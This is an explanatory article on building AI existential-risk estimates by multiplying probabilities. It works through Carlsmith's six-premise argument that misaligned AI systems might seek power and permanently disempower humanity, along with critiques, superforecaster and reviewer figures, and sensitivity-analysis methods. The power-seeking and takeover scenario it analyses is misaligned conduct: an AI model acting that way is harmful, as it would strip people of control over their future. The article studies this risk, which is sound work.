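# Multiplying Probability Discounts in AI Risk Estimates, and How Sensitive the Result Is to Each Factor

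## What does it mean to estimate risk by multiplying probabilities?

Many published estimates of the risk from artificial intelligence (AI) are products of several numbers, called factors. The estimator splits a feared outcome into steps, assigns a probability to each step and multiplies the probabilities. People who compare ways of reducing the risk often multiply by further factors: the chance that a piece of research will be relevant, the share of the danger it would remove, and an allowance for doubt about how much the outcome matters. Half a dozen moderate-looking factors can yield a result like 0.00003, and a grant of several million dollars may depend on whether that result is roughly right.

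The method predates concern about AI. In 1961 the astronomer Frank Drake expressed the number of detectable civilisations in the galaxy as a product of seven quantities, most of them unknown. Around the same time, engineers at Bell Laboratories began drawing fault trees, diagrams that show which combinations of smaller failures would cause an accident, so that they could calculate the probability of the accident from the probabilities of those failures.

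### Degrees of belief and expected value

An engineer using a fault tree can often look up how frequently a given valve sticks, but there is no record of AI catastrophes to count. AI risk estimates therefore use subjective probabilities, which are numbers from 0 to 1 that express how strongly someone believes a claim, given what they know. Two people can hold very different probabilities without either making an arithmetic mistake. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists several current estimates of the chance of catastrophe from AI. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, has estimated 10 to 25 percent, Elon Musk around 20 percent, and the AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy 99.99 percent. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the methods behind today's systems, put it at 10 to 20 percent and told CNN that anyone who offers such a number is "really just making a wild guess".

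Hinton's complaint applies to the factors of a product as much as to a single overall estimate, since multiplying guesses does not turn them into measurements. Multiplying does force some consistency, though. Someone who gives a 50 percent chance that dangerous AI arrives, and a 20 percent chance of catastrophe if it does, must accept a 10 percent chance that both happen and cannot also believe that chance is 30 percent.

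People usually estimate a risk to help make a decision, and the usual way to use probabilities in a decision is to calculate expected value, which is the sum of the values of the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A ticket with a one in ten chance of paying $50, and otherwise worthless, has an expected value of $5. In AI risk, existential catastrophe tends to dominate the sum. The term means human extinction or a permanent loss of most of what humanity's future could have been worth. If nothing else in the sum matters much, a project that lowers the probability of existential catastrophe by 0.0001 is worth 0.0001 times the value of avoiding one. A tenfold error in the estimated reduction in probability therefore changes the project's estimated value as much as a tenfold error in the value of avoiding a catastrophe.

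### The chain rule

The conditional probability of B given A, written P(B|A), is the probability of B on the supposition that A is true. For two claims,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B|A),

and applying the same step again gives the chain rule for three:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B|A) × P(C|A and B).

If A holds in 500 of 1,000 equally likely futures, P(A) is 0.5. If B holds in 100 of those 500, P(B|A) is 0.2. If C holds in 10 of those 100, P(C|A and B) is 0.1. All three then hold in 10 of the 1,000 futures, so their joint probability is 0.01, which equals 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1.

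The rule is a theorem that holds for any number of claims, in any order, whether or not they are related. The difficulty is choosing the right numbers. The 0.1 for C is the share of the 100 futures with both A and B in which C also holds, and C may be much more or much less common in those 100 than in the full thousand. An estimator who multiplies by the overall probability of C instead has implicitly assumed that C is independent of A and B, which can badly distort the result.

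A workshop poster from Imperial College London describes estimating AI risk by taking each point in the argument as conditional on the one before, assigning probabilities, and multiplying them. This is almost right, but each point has to be conditional on all the earlier ones. The two methods agree when each step includes the earlier ones, as when AI systems seizing power implies that somebody has built them. They can differ when an earlier step, such as one about commercial incentives, affects the probability of a later step and the steps in between don't establish whether the earlier one is true.

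### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of this kind comes from *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) by Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. Carlsmith asked how likely it was that AI systems would permanently take power away from humanity by 2070. He considered systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power today, such as scientific research or military strategy, that make and carry out plans, and that model the world well enough to predict what they would gain from power over people. The worry is that such systems will be misaligned, meaning here that flaws in their objectives lead them to seek power in ways nobody intended.

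Carlsmith split the question into six premises and gave each a probability conditional on all the earlier ones being true. The short names in the table come from Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophical critique of the argument. The last column shows the product of Carlsmith's probabilities from the first row through the current one.

| Premise (by 2070) | Probability, given the rows above | Running product |
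|---|---|---|
| Possibility: it becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| Incentives: there are strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Alignment difficulty: systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Power-seeking: some deployed systems do seek power in this way and cause more than a trillion dollars of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
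| Disempowerment: the power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| Catastrophe: this loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith gives the result as about 5 percent; to one decimal it is 5.1.

He supports some of these numbers more fully than others, and says so. The 65 percent for Possibility is his own forecast of AI progress, which the report does not argue for. The 80 percent for Incentives allows for the possibility that collections of narrow, specialised systems do most of the work and nobody needs systems that plan and are strategically aware. He puts Power-seeking at 65 percent rather than higher largely because he expects that smaller failures would serve as warnings first, and that companies and governments would have strong reasons to avoid trillion-dollar accidents. Disempowerment is at 40 percent because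 a trillion dollars of damage, about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, is still very far from the end of human control. He says he has not thought very much about the 95 percent for Catastrophe.

An appendix to the report shows that a premise's probability can change when an earlier premise is dropped. Carlsmith restates the argument there with fewer premises, and Incentives is no longer a separate step. His probability for Alignment difficulty then falls from 40 to 35 percent, because without strong incentives fewer misaligned systems would look worth deploying. Since he gives strong incentives a probability of 80 percent, these figures imply a 15 percent probability for Alignment difficulty without them, which he does not state (0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.35). His 40 percent is therefore the wrong number for an argument that lacks the Incentives premise. Thorstad restates the six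 premises as unconditional claims. That does no harm when the question is whether each premise is true, but the table's percentages do not apply to the premises in that form.

Carlsmith thought his premises were too imprecise for real forecasting, and he asked readers to hold the numbers very lightly. When he used low and high guesses for the premises, the total ranged from about 0.1 percent to about 40 percent. His central estimate moved between about 1 and 10 percent depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind. He noted that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it, and that the whole story felt to him like one very specific way for the future to go, the kind that usually turns out wrong. He also listed several biases that can affect many-step arguments, including what the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy,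 in which splitting a claim into many steps makes it look less likely than it is.

If the six probabilities are right, their product is a lower bound on the total risk, because the chain rule gives the probability that all six premises hold, and a catastrophe could happen without all six. Somebody might deploy a power-seeking system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive, or a system that lacks one of the three properties might seek power anyway. Carlsmith said he would probably add a percentage point or two for such cases and called the adjustment "especially unprincipled". Even the adjusted figure leaves out catastrophes in which AI gives too much power to the wrong people, as well as anything after 2070. But a reader who thinks that 40 percent for Disempowerment is far too high has no reason to accept 5 percent as a minimum.

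These numbers are from 2021. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note to the report that put his overall estimate at more than 10 percent. He did not revise the six original percentages in the note, so a reader cannot tell from it which ones he had changed his mind about. Doubling either of the 40 percent figures would bring the product to just over 10 percent, and so would raising the probability of each of the first five premises by about a seventh. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, Carlsmith wrote of a "double-digit" probability that the technology destroys the entire future of the human species. That statement has no 2070 deadline and does not rest on the six premises, so it is not simply an update of the 5 percent.

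### Why split the question up

In the report, Carlsmith says he puts numbers on the premises, rather than just stating a total, because they communicate more than a phrase like "significant risk" and make it easier to disagree productively. In the later essay, he recalls a broader ambition of his team at Open Philanthropy. They wanted a thoughtful outsider who did not trust the organisation's staff to be able to follow its views on AI, and then either be persuaded or point to where the reasoning went wrong.

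Critics have disputed different factors. Thorstad reports that some attack Possibility, doubting that anyone will be able to build systems this powerful by 2070, while others question whether the most troubling kinds of disempowerment will come about. Thorstad himself disputes the support for Alignment difficulty and Power-seeking. Both rely on the idea that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with all sorts of goals will pursue it. He replies that an agent won't necessarily pursue something just because it is useful. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he still would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. An AI system would have to care so little about everything else that it would accept the ruin of humanity in order to gain power, and he finds no good argument that it would. Accepting his argument doesn't require changing the estimates for Possibility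 and Incentives.

The clearest example of why splitting the estimate is useful comes from superforecasters, people with unusually good records in forecasting competitions, whom the company Good Judgment asked to work through the same premises. *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* (Carlsmith, 2023) reports their median answers: 80 percent for Possibility, 90 for Incentives, 58 for Alignment difficulty, 25 for Power-seeking, 5 for Disempowerment and 40 for Catastrophe. Their overall estimate was 1 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 5 percent.

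From the totals alone one would conclude that the superforecasters were generally more relaxed. On the first half of the argument they were more worried than Carlsmith was. Their first three numbers multiply to about 42 percent, twice his 21. The disagreement is all in what happens next, where their last three multiply to 0.5 percent and his to about 25. So an argument with them about how fast AI is progressing, or about whether alignment is hard, would be an argument about the wrong thing. (Their six medians multiply to only about 0.2 percent, not 1. Medians do not in general multiply: the median forecaster on one premise need not be the median forecaster on the next, and people may also give a different answer when they judge the whole claim directly.)

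Splitting the question does not make people agree. The AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, accepted that the risk was at least 5 percent but thought that number was much too low. A reader commenting on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives Thorstad's overall probability as 0.00002 percent, about 250,000 times smaller than Carlsmith's 5 percent. A gap that large in a product can come from one enormous disagreement or from several moderate ones in the same direction, and readers can tell which only by comparing the estimates for each factor.

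### Three kinds of discount

The factors in these products express different sorts of doubt, and it is useful to keep them apart.

A scenario discount is a factor for the chance that the scenario assumed in the estimate happens. Carlsmith's first five premises are all of this kind, since we will eventually find out whether anyone builds the systems and whether those systems seek power.

An evidence discount is a factor for the chance that the argument or finding relied on is right and applies to the case. Carlsmith's product has no separate factor for this kind of doubt about one's own reasoning. He tried instead to "hazily incorporate" such doubts, including the selected company he kept and the specificity of the story, into the six percentages. Other estimators make the adjustment explicitly. *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's why*, a personal estimate built from a list of claims, reports 42.22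 percent from the author's own reasoning and 17.42 percent after allowing for other considerations, or about 0.41 times as much. Most of the rise since the author's previous estimate came from making that adjustment smaller, and only a modest part from news about AI. Either practice is defensible, but it is a mistake to lower a scenario discount because the argument for it looks weak and then multiply by an evidence discount for the same weakness.

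A value discount is a factor that accounts for uncertainty about how much the outcome matters, either morally or because the loss might not be permanent. Carlsmith's Catastrophe premise is a value discount, although it is presented as one more step in the story. The earlier premises already have humanity losing power permanently, so this one only concerns how bad that would be. Someone might think it less than catastrophic because the AI systems' own future could be very valuable, or because they see no moral loss in possible people never coming to exist. Superforecasters put the premise at 40 percent, but Carlsmith calls it substantially a matter of ethics and gives that as an additional reason not to defer to forecasters on it. Replacing his 95 percent with their 40 percent, while keeping his other estimates, lowers the total from 5.1 to 2.2 percent.

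Some factors are sizes rather than probabilities. An estimate of the value of a piece of research will usually contain the fraction of a risk that the research removes, and a counterfactual share, which is the part of a result that would not have happened without the work. It may also contain a moral weight. The chain rule does not cover these factors, but they belong in the product because expected value multiplies probabilities by sizes. The distinction between sizes and probabilities is not sharp. "The research removes 2 percent of the risk" might mean that it makes every dangerous system slightly safer, or that it has one chance in fifty of solving the whole problem and otherwise does nothing. The expected value is the same on both readings, but the evidence for them would look quite different, and an estimator who has not decided between them will have trouble defending the number.

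### The example programme

A single invented case can show how the parts fit together and how they can go wrong. The example programme is a research programme that costs 10 million dollars and aims to make advanced AI safer. Its numbers are round so that anyone can redo the arithmetic, and they are not estimates of real research.

| Factor | What it stands for | Kind | Value | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
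| A | Developers build dangerous AI in the period | Scenario discount | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | Given A, that AI causes an existential catastrophe if the programme does not run | Scenario discount | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| C | The research applies to those systems | Evidence discount | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| D | Fraction of the risk that the research removes if it applies | Size of effect | 0.02 | 0.0002 |
| E | Counterfactual share | Size of effect | 0.3 | 0.00006 |
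| F | Allowance for doubt about how much the outcome matters | Value discount | 0.5 | 0.00003 |

A and B start an ordinary chain of probabilities. Their product, 0.1, is the probability that dangerous AI arrives and, without the programme, causes an existential catastrophe. C continues the chain as the probability that the research applies to the AI systems in those futures. This may well be lower than the probability that it applies to AI systems in general, because the futures that end in catastrophe are likely to be the ones where known methods failed.

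Factor D is the fraction of the risk that the research removes where it applies, here one fiftieth. Multiplying by D gives 0.0002, which is a reduction in the probability of catastrophe, whereas the earlier products were probabilities of a chain of events in the table. Factor E is the share of the benefit that would not have come about anyway. A value of 0.3 means that 70 percent would have, perhaps because another group would have published the same results a little later. Multiplying by E brings the reduction to 0.00006, or about 1 in 16,700.

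F halves this to 0.00003, which is the change in probability multiplied by a weight for moral doubts about the long-term future. Those doubts don't affect how many catastrophes the programme prevents, so 0.00003 is not itself a change in probability, and it makes sense only alongside a statement of what counts as full value. Anyone comparing this programme with another should check that both figures include a value discount or that neither does. Otherwise, the discount will add a spurious factor of two to the comparison.

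## How much does the result change when one factor changes?

Halving F, the value discount in the example programme, halves the result. So does halving any of the other five factors. The elasticity of a result with respect to a factor is the percentage change in the result when that factor changes by one percent, and in a pure product it is 1 for every factor. Logarithms make this easy to see, because they turn the product into a sum:

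log(result) = log A + log B + log C + log D + log E + log F.

Raising any factor by 1 percent adds the same small amount to the right-hand side, regardless of where the factor is in the chain or whether it is a probability or a size of effect.

The same absolute change affects the result more when the factor is smaller. Adding 0.01 to A, from 0.50 to 0.51, raises the result by 2 percent, while adding 0.01 to D, from 0.02 to 0.03, raises it by 50 percent. A disagreement about whether D is 0.02 or 0.03 therefore changes the result more than twice as much as a disagreement about whether A is 0.5 or 0.6, even though the disagreement about A may seem larger to the people having it.

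The elasticity drops below 1 when an estimator adds a separate probability to the product. If Carlsmith added 1.5 percentage points to his 5.1 percent estimate to cover catastrophes that don't fit his premises, a 10 percent increase in the probability of one premise would raise the total by only about 7.7 percent, because the added 1.5 points wouldn't change.

### Varying one factor at a time

Since all six elasticities are the same, they can't show which factor deserves the most attention. The factors differ in how uncertain they are. Suppose the estimator gives every factor in the example programme a 90 percent range, one that should contain the right value nine times in ten.

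For D and E, which are sizes, the range expresses ordinary uncertainty about a quantity. A range for a probability sounds odd, because a probability already expresses uncertainty. It can be read as the estimator's 90 percent confidence that a thorough investigation would leave them with a probability inside the range. *A model based approach to AI existential risk*, an article from the Modelling Transformative AI Risk project, turns Carlsmith's argument into an interactive model. It calls this second layer of uncertainty "meta-uncertainty" and treats it as a measure of how far new information would move someone's beliefs.

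One-at-a-time analysis sets each factor to the lowest and then the highest value in its range while the other five stay at their central values. When all six factors are at their central values, the result is 0.00003.

| Factor | Central value | 90 percent range | Result at the low end | Result at the high end | High divided by low |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: dangerous AI is built | 0.5 | 0.3 to 0.8 | 0.000018 | 0.000048 | 2.7 |
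| B: it causes a catastrophe | 0.2 | 0.02 to 0.6 | 0.000003 | 0.00009 | 30 |
| C: the research applies | 0.1 | 0.02 to 0.3 | 0.000006 | 0.00009 | 15 |
| D: fraction of risk removed | 0.02 | 0.001 to 0.1 | 0.0000015 | 0.00015 | 100 |
| E: counterfactual share | 0.3 | 0.1 to 0.6 | 0.00001 | 0.00006 | 6 |
| F: value discount | 0.5 | 0.1 to 1 | 0.000006 | 0.00006 | 10 |

Varying D alone changes the result a hundredfold, from 0.0000015 to 0.00015. Varying A changes it less than threefold, so even a perfect forecast of whether developers will build dangerous AI would do little to settle what the programme is worth.

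Analysts often draw such a table as a tornado diagram, with one horizontal bar per factor and the longest bar at the top. Another common chart, the spider diagram, plots the result against the same percentage change in every input. Kozlova and Yeomans (2026) point out in *Sensitivity analysis in real options studies* that equal percentage changes are rarely realistic. They are also useless for ranking the factors in a pure product, because every elasticity is 1 and all six lines would lie on top of each other.

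The ranges are lopsided around the central values, which will matter when all the factors vary together. B can lower the result tenfold but raise it only threefold, and D can lower it twentyfold but raise it only fivefold.

### Shares of log variance

The last column of the table ranks the factors but does not show how much each one contributes to the total uncertainty. The logarithm of the result is the sum of the factors' logarithms, so if the factors are independent, its variance is the sum of the variances of those logarithms. A factor's share of log variance is the fraction of this total that comes from its own logarithm.

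Each factor's share follows from the width of its range. If the logarithm of a factor has a normal distribution, its 90 percent range is 3.29 standard deviations wide on the log scale, so its variance is proportional to the square of that width. D's range runs from 0.001 to 0.1, so its width is 2 in powers of ten, and the square of the width is 4. The squares for all six factors add up to 9.35, so D's share is 4/9.35, or 43 percent.

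| Factor | Width of range in powers of ten | Width squared | Share of log variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2.00 | 4.00 | 43% |
| B | 1.48 | 2.18 | 23% |
| C | 1.18 | 1.38 | 15% |
| F | 1.00 | 1.00 | 11% |
| E | 0.78 | 0.61 | 6% |
| A | 0.43 | 0.18 | 2% |

Squaring the widths on the log scale gives wide ranges a disproportionate share of the log variance. D's range is a little under five times as wide as A's on that scale, so its share is 22 times as large. D and B together account for two thirds of the log variance, and E and A together for about a twelfth.

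### All six factors together

Setting all six factors to the bottom of their ranges gives 0.0000000012, and setting them all to the top gives 0.0086, about seven million times as much. That range is far too wide to report. If the factors are independent, the chance that all six exceed their upper limits is one in 64 million.

A Monte Carlo simulation gives a better idea of the spread. A computer draws a random value for each factor from a distribution that fits its range, multiplies the six values, and repeats this many thousands of times. It then calculates the median, the mean and any percentile range from the results.

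If every factor is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm has a normal distribution, the product is lognormal too and the answer can be worked out by hand. The median of each factor is the square root of its low end times its high end, which is 0.49 for A, 0.11 for B, 0.077 for C, 0.01 for D, 0.24 for E and 0.32 for F. The median of the result is the product of these medians, 0.0000032. The width of its 90 percent range is the square root of 9.35, or 3.06 powers of ten, so the range runs from about 0.0000001 to about 0.00011. The mean of a lognormal is its median times exp(σ²/2), where σ is the standard deviation of the natural logarithm. Here σ is 2.14, so the multiplier is 9.9 and the mean is 0.000032.

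The mean of the simulated draws is ten times the median, because the distribution is symmetrical on a log scale but the mean is taken on the ordinary scale. On that scale, a draw 30 times the median is 29 medians above it, while a draw one thirtieth of the median is less than one median below it. About 14 percent of the draws exceed the mean, and they supply about 86 percent of it. In a typical draw the programme does very little, and most of its estimated value comes from the minority of draws in which several factors turn out well together.

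Expected value uses the mean because it weights each possibility by its probability. If D were equally likely to be 0.001 or 0.1, the expected fraction of the risk removed would be the average of the two, 0.0505. The geometric midpoint, 0.01, is about a fifth as large. A funder who used it would ignore most of the value of the case where the research works. A funder with a hundred independent programmes like this one should expect a total about a hundred times the mean, although more than 80 of the programmes would probably fall short of the mean.

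The original estimate of 0.00003 is close to the mean because the central values in the table (0.5, 0.2, 0.1, 0.02, 0.3 and 0.5) are fairly close to the means of the six distributions (0.51, 0.19, 0.11, 0.027, 0.28 and 0.40). When factors are independent, the mean of their product is the product of their means. If the estimator had filled in the table with medians instead, the estimate would have been ten times too low for a calculation of expected value. People who are asked for a "best guess" don't always know whether they are giving a mean or a median.

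Lognormals are convenient but wrong here, because they allow values above 1 and none of the six factors can exceed 1. F's upper limit is exactly 1, so 5 percent of its draws are above 1, and about 8 percent of the draws of all six factors include at least one such value. Capping every factor at 1 lowers the mean to about 0.000028 and barely changes the median, so the error is small. It would be larger if the ranges were closer to 1. A real model would use distributions that stay between 0 and 1, such as the beta distribution or the logit-normal, in which the logarithm of the odds is normal.

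Estimating the mean by simulation also takes many draws. With 1,000 draws from the lognormal model, the standard error is about 30 percent of the mean, because the estimate depends heavily on how many rare high values are drawn. With 100,000 draws, it falls to about 3 percent. The median stabilizes with far fewer draws, so people may be tempted to report it instead.

Confusing the two has caused trouble with Carlsmith's estimate. *A model based approach to AI existential risk* describes a forum article by a pseudonymous author, Froolow, who added uncertainty to each of the six premises and concluded that the risk was lower than Carlsmith thought. The interactive model reproduces the effect. As the spread around all six premises widens, the median falls from 5 percent to about 0.75 percent, while the mean hardly moves. (It does slip slightly, because the model holds the median of each premise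 fixed as the spread grows. Holding the means fixed removes even that.)

The article argues that knowing less about AI does not make the world safer. Someone who is uncertain about a probability should act on its mean, and if the factors are independent, widening the uncertainty around each factor's mean does not change the mean of their product. The article also notes that the effect on the median reverses if one lists six things that must all go right for humanity to survive, instead of six that must all go wrong for a catastrophe, so that more uncertainty appears to make catastrophe more likely.

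The same mathematics does change the answer to some other questions. Anders Sandberg, Eric Drexler and Toby Ord put explicit uncertainty into the Drake equation and found that the apparent absence of aliens was no longer surprising. They were estimating the probability that the number of detectable civilisations is below one, which depends on the lower part of the distribution, and making the factors more uncertain puts more of the distribution there. The median and the lower tail are also the right things to look at when asking how likely this programme is to achieve almost nothing.

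### Carlsmith's premises

Carlsmith's six probabilities are much larger than most of the factors in the example programme, which limits how much raising any one of them can increase the total. A premise at 95 percent, for example, can rise by only 5 percentage points. The table changes one premise at a time, capped at 100 percent, except in the last row, where all six change. The total before any changes is 5.1 percent.

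| Premise | Carlsmith's value | Total if 10 points lower | Total if 10 points higher | Total if certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Incentives | 80% | 4.5% | 5.8% | 6.4% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Power-seeking | 65% | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.9% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 3.9% | 6.4% | 12.8% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 4.6% | 5.4% | 5.4% |
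| All six | | 1.6% | 12.7% | 100% |

If a reader is now certain that somebody will build systems of the kind Carlsmith described, they can set Possibility, the first premise, to 100 percent, but this raises the total only to 7.9 percent. Faster AI progress therefore can't make Carlsmith's estimate high through the first premise alone. It would also have to change the later premises, and it might well do so, for instance by leaving less time to correct early failures.

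Modest changes in the same direction compound quickly. Raising all six premises by ten points gives 12.7 percent, and lowering them all by ten points gives 1.6 percent. Reasonable people can easily differ by ten points on a premise, and one person might change their mind by that much over a few months. Someone generally more pessimistic than Carlsmith might arrive at 12.7 percent without disagreeing sharply with him about any premise.

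Raising a premise from 40 percent to 100 percent multiplies the product by 2.5, but lowering it toward zero can shrink the product by any factor. An optimist who is confident that a single premise is false can therefore bring the product close to zero, whereas a pessimist has to be confident that nearly all the premises are true to bring it close to one.

Carlsmith also tried a rough model that sampled each premise's probability from a range. The totals varied somewhat less than when he set all the premises to their low or high ends, as one would expect, since random draws are seldom all low or all high. He cautioned that the model did not capture some of the correlations between premises.

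### Where the reviewers disagree

Carlsmith's own uncertainty is one guide to which premises matter. Another is how far other people disagree about them. Open Philanthropy asked a number of people to review the report, and the table in *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* gives their probabilities for the individual premises. The reviews date from 2023 or earlier, so they are a record of how these people disagreed then. Nine of the twelve gave a usable number for all six premises. (Soares merged several premises, one reviewer gave no number for Catastrophe, and one anonymous reviewer gave mostly upper and lower limits.)

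The method of squared widths does not quite work here, because the reviewers' answers are not independent. Someone who thinks that alignment will be hard often also thinks that failures will be hard to contain. A slightly different calculation still divides the variance exactly. Each premise's share is the covariance, across reviewers, between the logarithm of its probability and the logarithm of the whole product, divided by the variance of the logarithm of the product. A premise gets a large share if the reviewers who give it a low probability also have a low product.

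| Premise | Range of answers | Share of disagreement, nine reviewers | Share without Thorstad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possibility | 25% to 90% | 1% | 20% |
| Incentives | 20% to 90% | 9% | 2% |
| Alignment difficulty | 0.1% to 80% | 48% | 25% |
| Power-seeking | 10% to 90% | 6% | 17% |
| Disempowerment | 0.5% to 95% | 36% | 25% |
| Catastrophe | 50% to 98% | 0% | 11% |

Alignment difficulty accounts for about half of the disagreement among all nine, and Disempowerment for most of the rest. This is almost entirely because Thorstad put Alignment difficulty at 0.1 percent and Disempowerment at 0.5 percent, while nobody else went below 15 percent and 20 percent respectively. His total is lower than Carlsmith's because his answers are lower by a factor of 400 on Alignment difficulty, 80 on Disempowerment, 4 on Incentives and about 2 on Power-seeking. He is slightly higher than Carlsmith on Possibility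 and Catastrophe.

The other eight reviewers' products range from about 0.4 to 44 percent, and no single premise explains the spread. Alignment difficulty and Disempowerment still contribute the most, a quarter of the spread each, but Possibility contributes almost as much. Two reviewers put Possibility at 25 and 30 percent because they expected AI to progress slowly, and they have the two lowest products of the eight. Estimates for Power-seeking vary the most, but it ranks only fourth in its contribution to the spread. The reviewer who gave it 10 percent, an anonymous software engineer, gave 80 or 90 percent to three other premises, which offset much of the effect of the low estimate.

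These shares are rough because there are so few reviewers, and the change from the third column to the fourth shows how much one person can alter them. Still, it seems safe to say that Incentives is not a main source of disagreement, and that Disempowerment has one of the largest shares in both columns. Disempowerment is also the premise on which the superforecasters differed most from Carlsmith.

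The calculation uses the product of each reviewer's six probabilities, which does not always match the reviewer's own estimate of the overall risk. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo's six probabilities multiply to 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent. His objections included a worry about the multiple-stage fallacy, and one would expect this difference from someone who thinks the six steps leave out part of the danger.

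### What one-at-a-time analysis misses

The simplest method, varying one factor at a time, is still very widespread. Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017), in *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that 42 percent of the sensitivity analyses used it. *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* (2022) likewise describes it as the method favoured in most applications. Kozlova and Yeomans found the same reliance on it in a review of 131 papers on real options, a way of valuing the freedom to delay, expand or abandon an investment.

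Changing one factor at a time is popular partly because it is easy to interpret, since any change in the output must come from the one input that moved. Saltelli and colleagues object that it leaves most of the possible combinations unexplored. They picture the ranges of three factors as the sides of a cube. Moving one factor at a time from the centre reaches the middle of each face but never a corner, and every point it reaches lies within a ball that fills about half of the cube. The ball's share of the space shrinks as factors are added, to about 8 percent for six factors, as in the example programme, and 0.25 percent for ten.

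In a product, the effect of changing one factor depends on the values of the others. In the example programme, raising B from 0.02 to 0.6 adds 0.0000044 to the result if D is 0.001, and 0.00044 if D is 0.1. This dependence is called an interaction. A sum has no interactions, because changing one term has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Kozlova and Yeomans note that one-at-a-time methods miss interactions even in a model as simple as quantity times price.

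Adding up the separate effects of changing Carlsmith's premises gives the wrong result for changing them all together. Lowering any one of the six premises by ten points takes between 0.5 and 1.3 points off his 5.1 percent estimate. These reductions add up to 5.3 points, which would put the estimate below zero, but lowering all six at once leaves 1.6 percent. For increases, adding the separate effects gives 10.2 percent, while raising all the premises together gives 12.7 percent.

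Varying two factors at a time detects interactions between pairs, but six factors already make 15 pairs, and this approach misses interactions among three or more. Variance-based methods instead vary every factor at once and then divide up the variance of the result. The best known use Sobol indices. A factor's first-order index is the fraction by which we would expect the variance to fall if we could fix that factor at its true value. Francom and Nachtsheim (2025), in *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, explain how the rest of the variance is divided among interactions between two factors, three factors and so on. A factor's total index is its first-order index plus the shares from all interactions that involve it.

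One example is a model of how materials deform under load, which has ten uncertain inputs. One input on its own accounts for about 70 percent of the variance in the model's output, and another for about 10 percent. The interaction between those two accounts for a further 6 percent, which changing one input at a time would miss.

On the log scale, the factors in the example programme don't interact, because the logarithm of a product is a sum. The first-order Sobol indices of the result's logarithm are therefore the shares of log variance: 43 percent for D, 23 percent for B and so on. On the ordinary scale, with the lognormal ranges, D's first-order index is only 6 percent, and the first-order indices of all six factors add up to about 10 percent. The other 90 percent of the variance comes from interactions, since very high results occur only when several factors are high together. (Capping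 the factors at 1 changes the split to about 16 percent from first-order effects and 84 percent from interactions.) The total indices are 87 percent for D, 66 for B, 50 for C, 39 for F, 26 for E and 9 for A. They add up to more than 100 percent because each interaction is counted once for every factor in it.

All of these measures rank the six factors in the same order, and so does the one-at-a-time table if one compares the ratios in its last column. For independent factors in a pure product, the one-at-a-time method therefore gives a reliable ranking, and shares of log variance show roughly how much each factor contributes to the uncertainty. But the one-at-a-time method does not show how uncertain the result is. D's range alone suggests that the programme's value is known to within a factor of 100, but the 90 percent range for the whole product spans a factor of more than 1,000.

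The Sobol method also assumes that the inputs are independent. For dependent inputs, Francom and Nachtsheim describe Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its members. They divide the variance among the inputs so that the shares still add up to the total.

Another technique, Monte Carlo filtering, helps show which factors determine whether a result exceeds a threshold. It separates the simulated draws that exceed the threshold from the rest, then compares the factors in the two groups. In the example programme, with the mean result of 0.000032 as the threshold, the geometric mean of D is 0.043 in the draws above it and 0.008 in the rest. For A, the figures are 0.52 and 0.48. If the programme turns out to have been very worthwhile, it will probably be because the research removed an unusually large part of the risk, and the probability that dangerous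 AI would arrive will have made very little difference.

### Where more research is worth most

Saltelli and colleagues call one use of such an analysis "factor prioritisation", finding the inputs that contribute most to the uncertainty so that people can collect more information about them. "Factor fixing" identifies inputs that contribute so little that the analyst can leave them at a single value. In the example programme, D is the first candidate for study and A is the obvious one to fix.

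The 90 percent range of the product currently spans a factor of about 1,100. If experiments narrowed D's range from a factor of 100 to a factor of 10 (say, 0.005 to 0.05), the product's range would span a factor of about 330. Narrowing A's range by the same proportion on the log scale would leave the product's range at a factor of almost 1,100. Even if D were known exactly, the product's range would span a factor of about 200, because B, C and F would still be very uncertain.

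Narrowing the range for D reduces its share of the uncertainty to 16 percent, and B now has the largest share, at 34 percent. It therefore makes sense to repeat the calculation whenever a range changes, and to switch to another factor when it becomes the main source of uncertainty.

Whether a factor is worth studying depends on how much research could reduce its uncertainty, as well as on its share of the log variance. Some factors are uncertain because nobody has studied them, and others because the evidence does not exist yet. Researchers might learn a good deal about D by testing a safety method on current AI systems, though it would be hard to know how well the results carry over, which C is meant to measure. F depends largely on moral questions that experiments will not settle. A factor with 15 percent of the log variance and a cheap, informative test may be a better place to start than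 one with 43 percent and no test. Research is also worth funding only if it could change somebody's decision, which depends on how close the estimate is to its break-even value.

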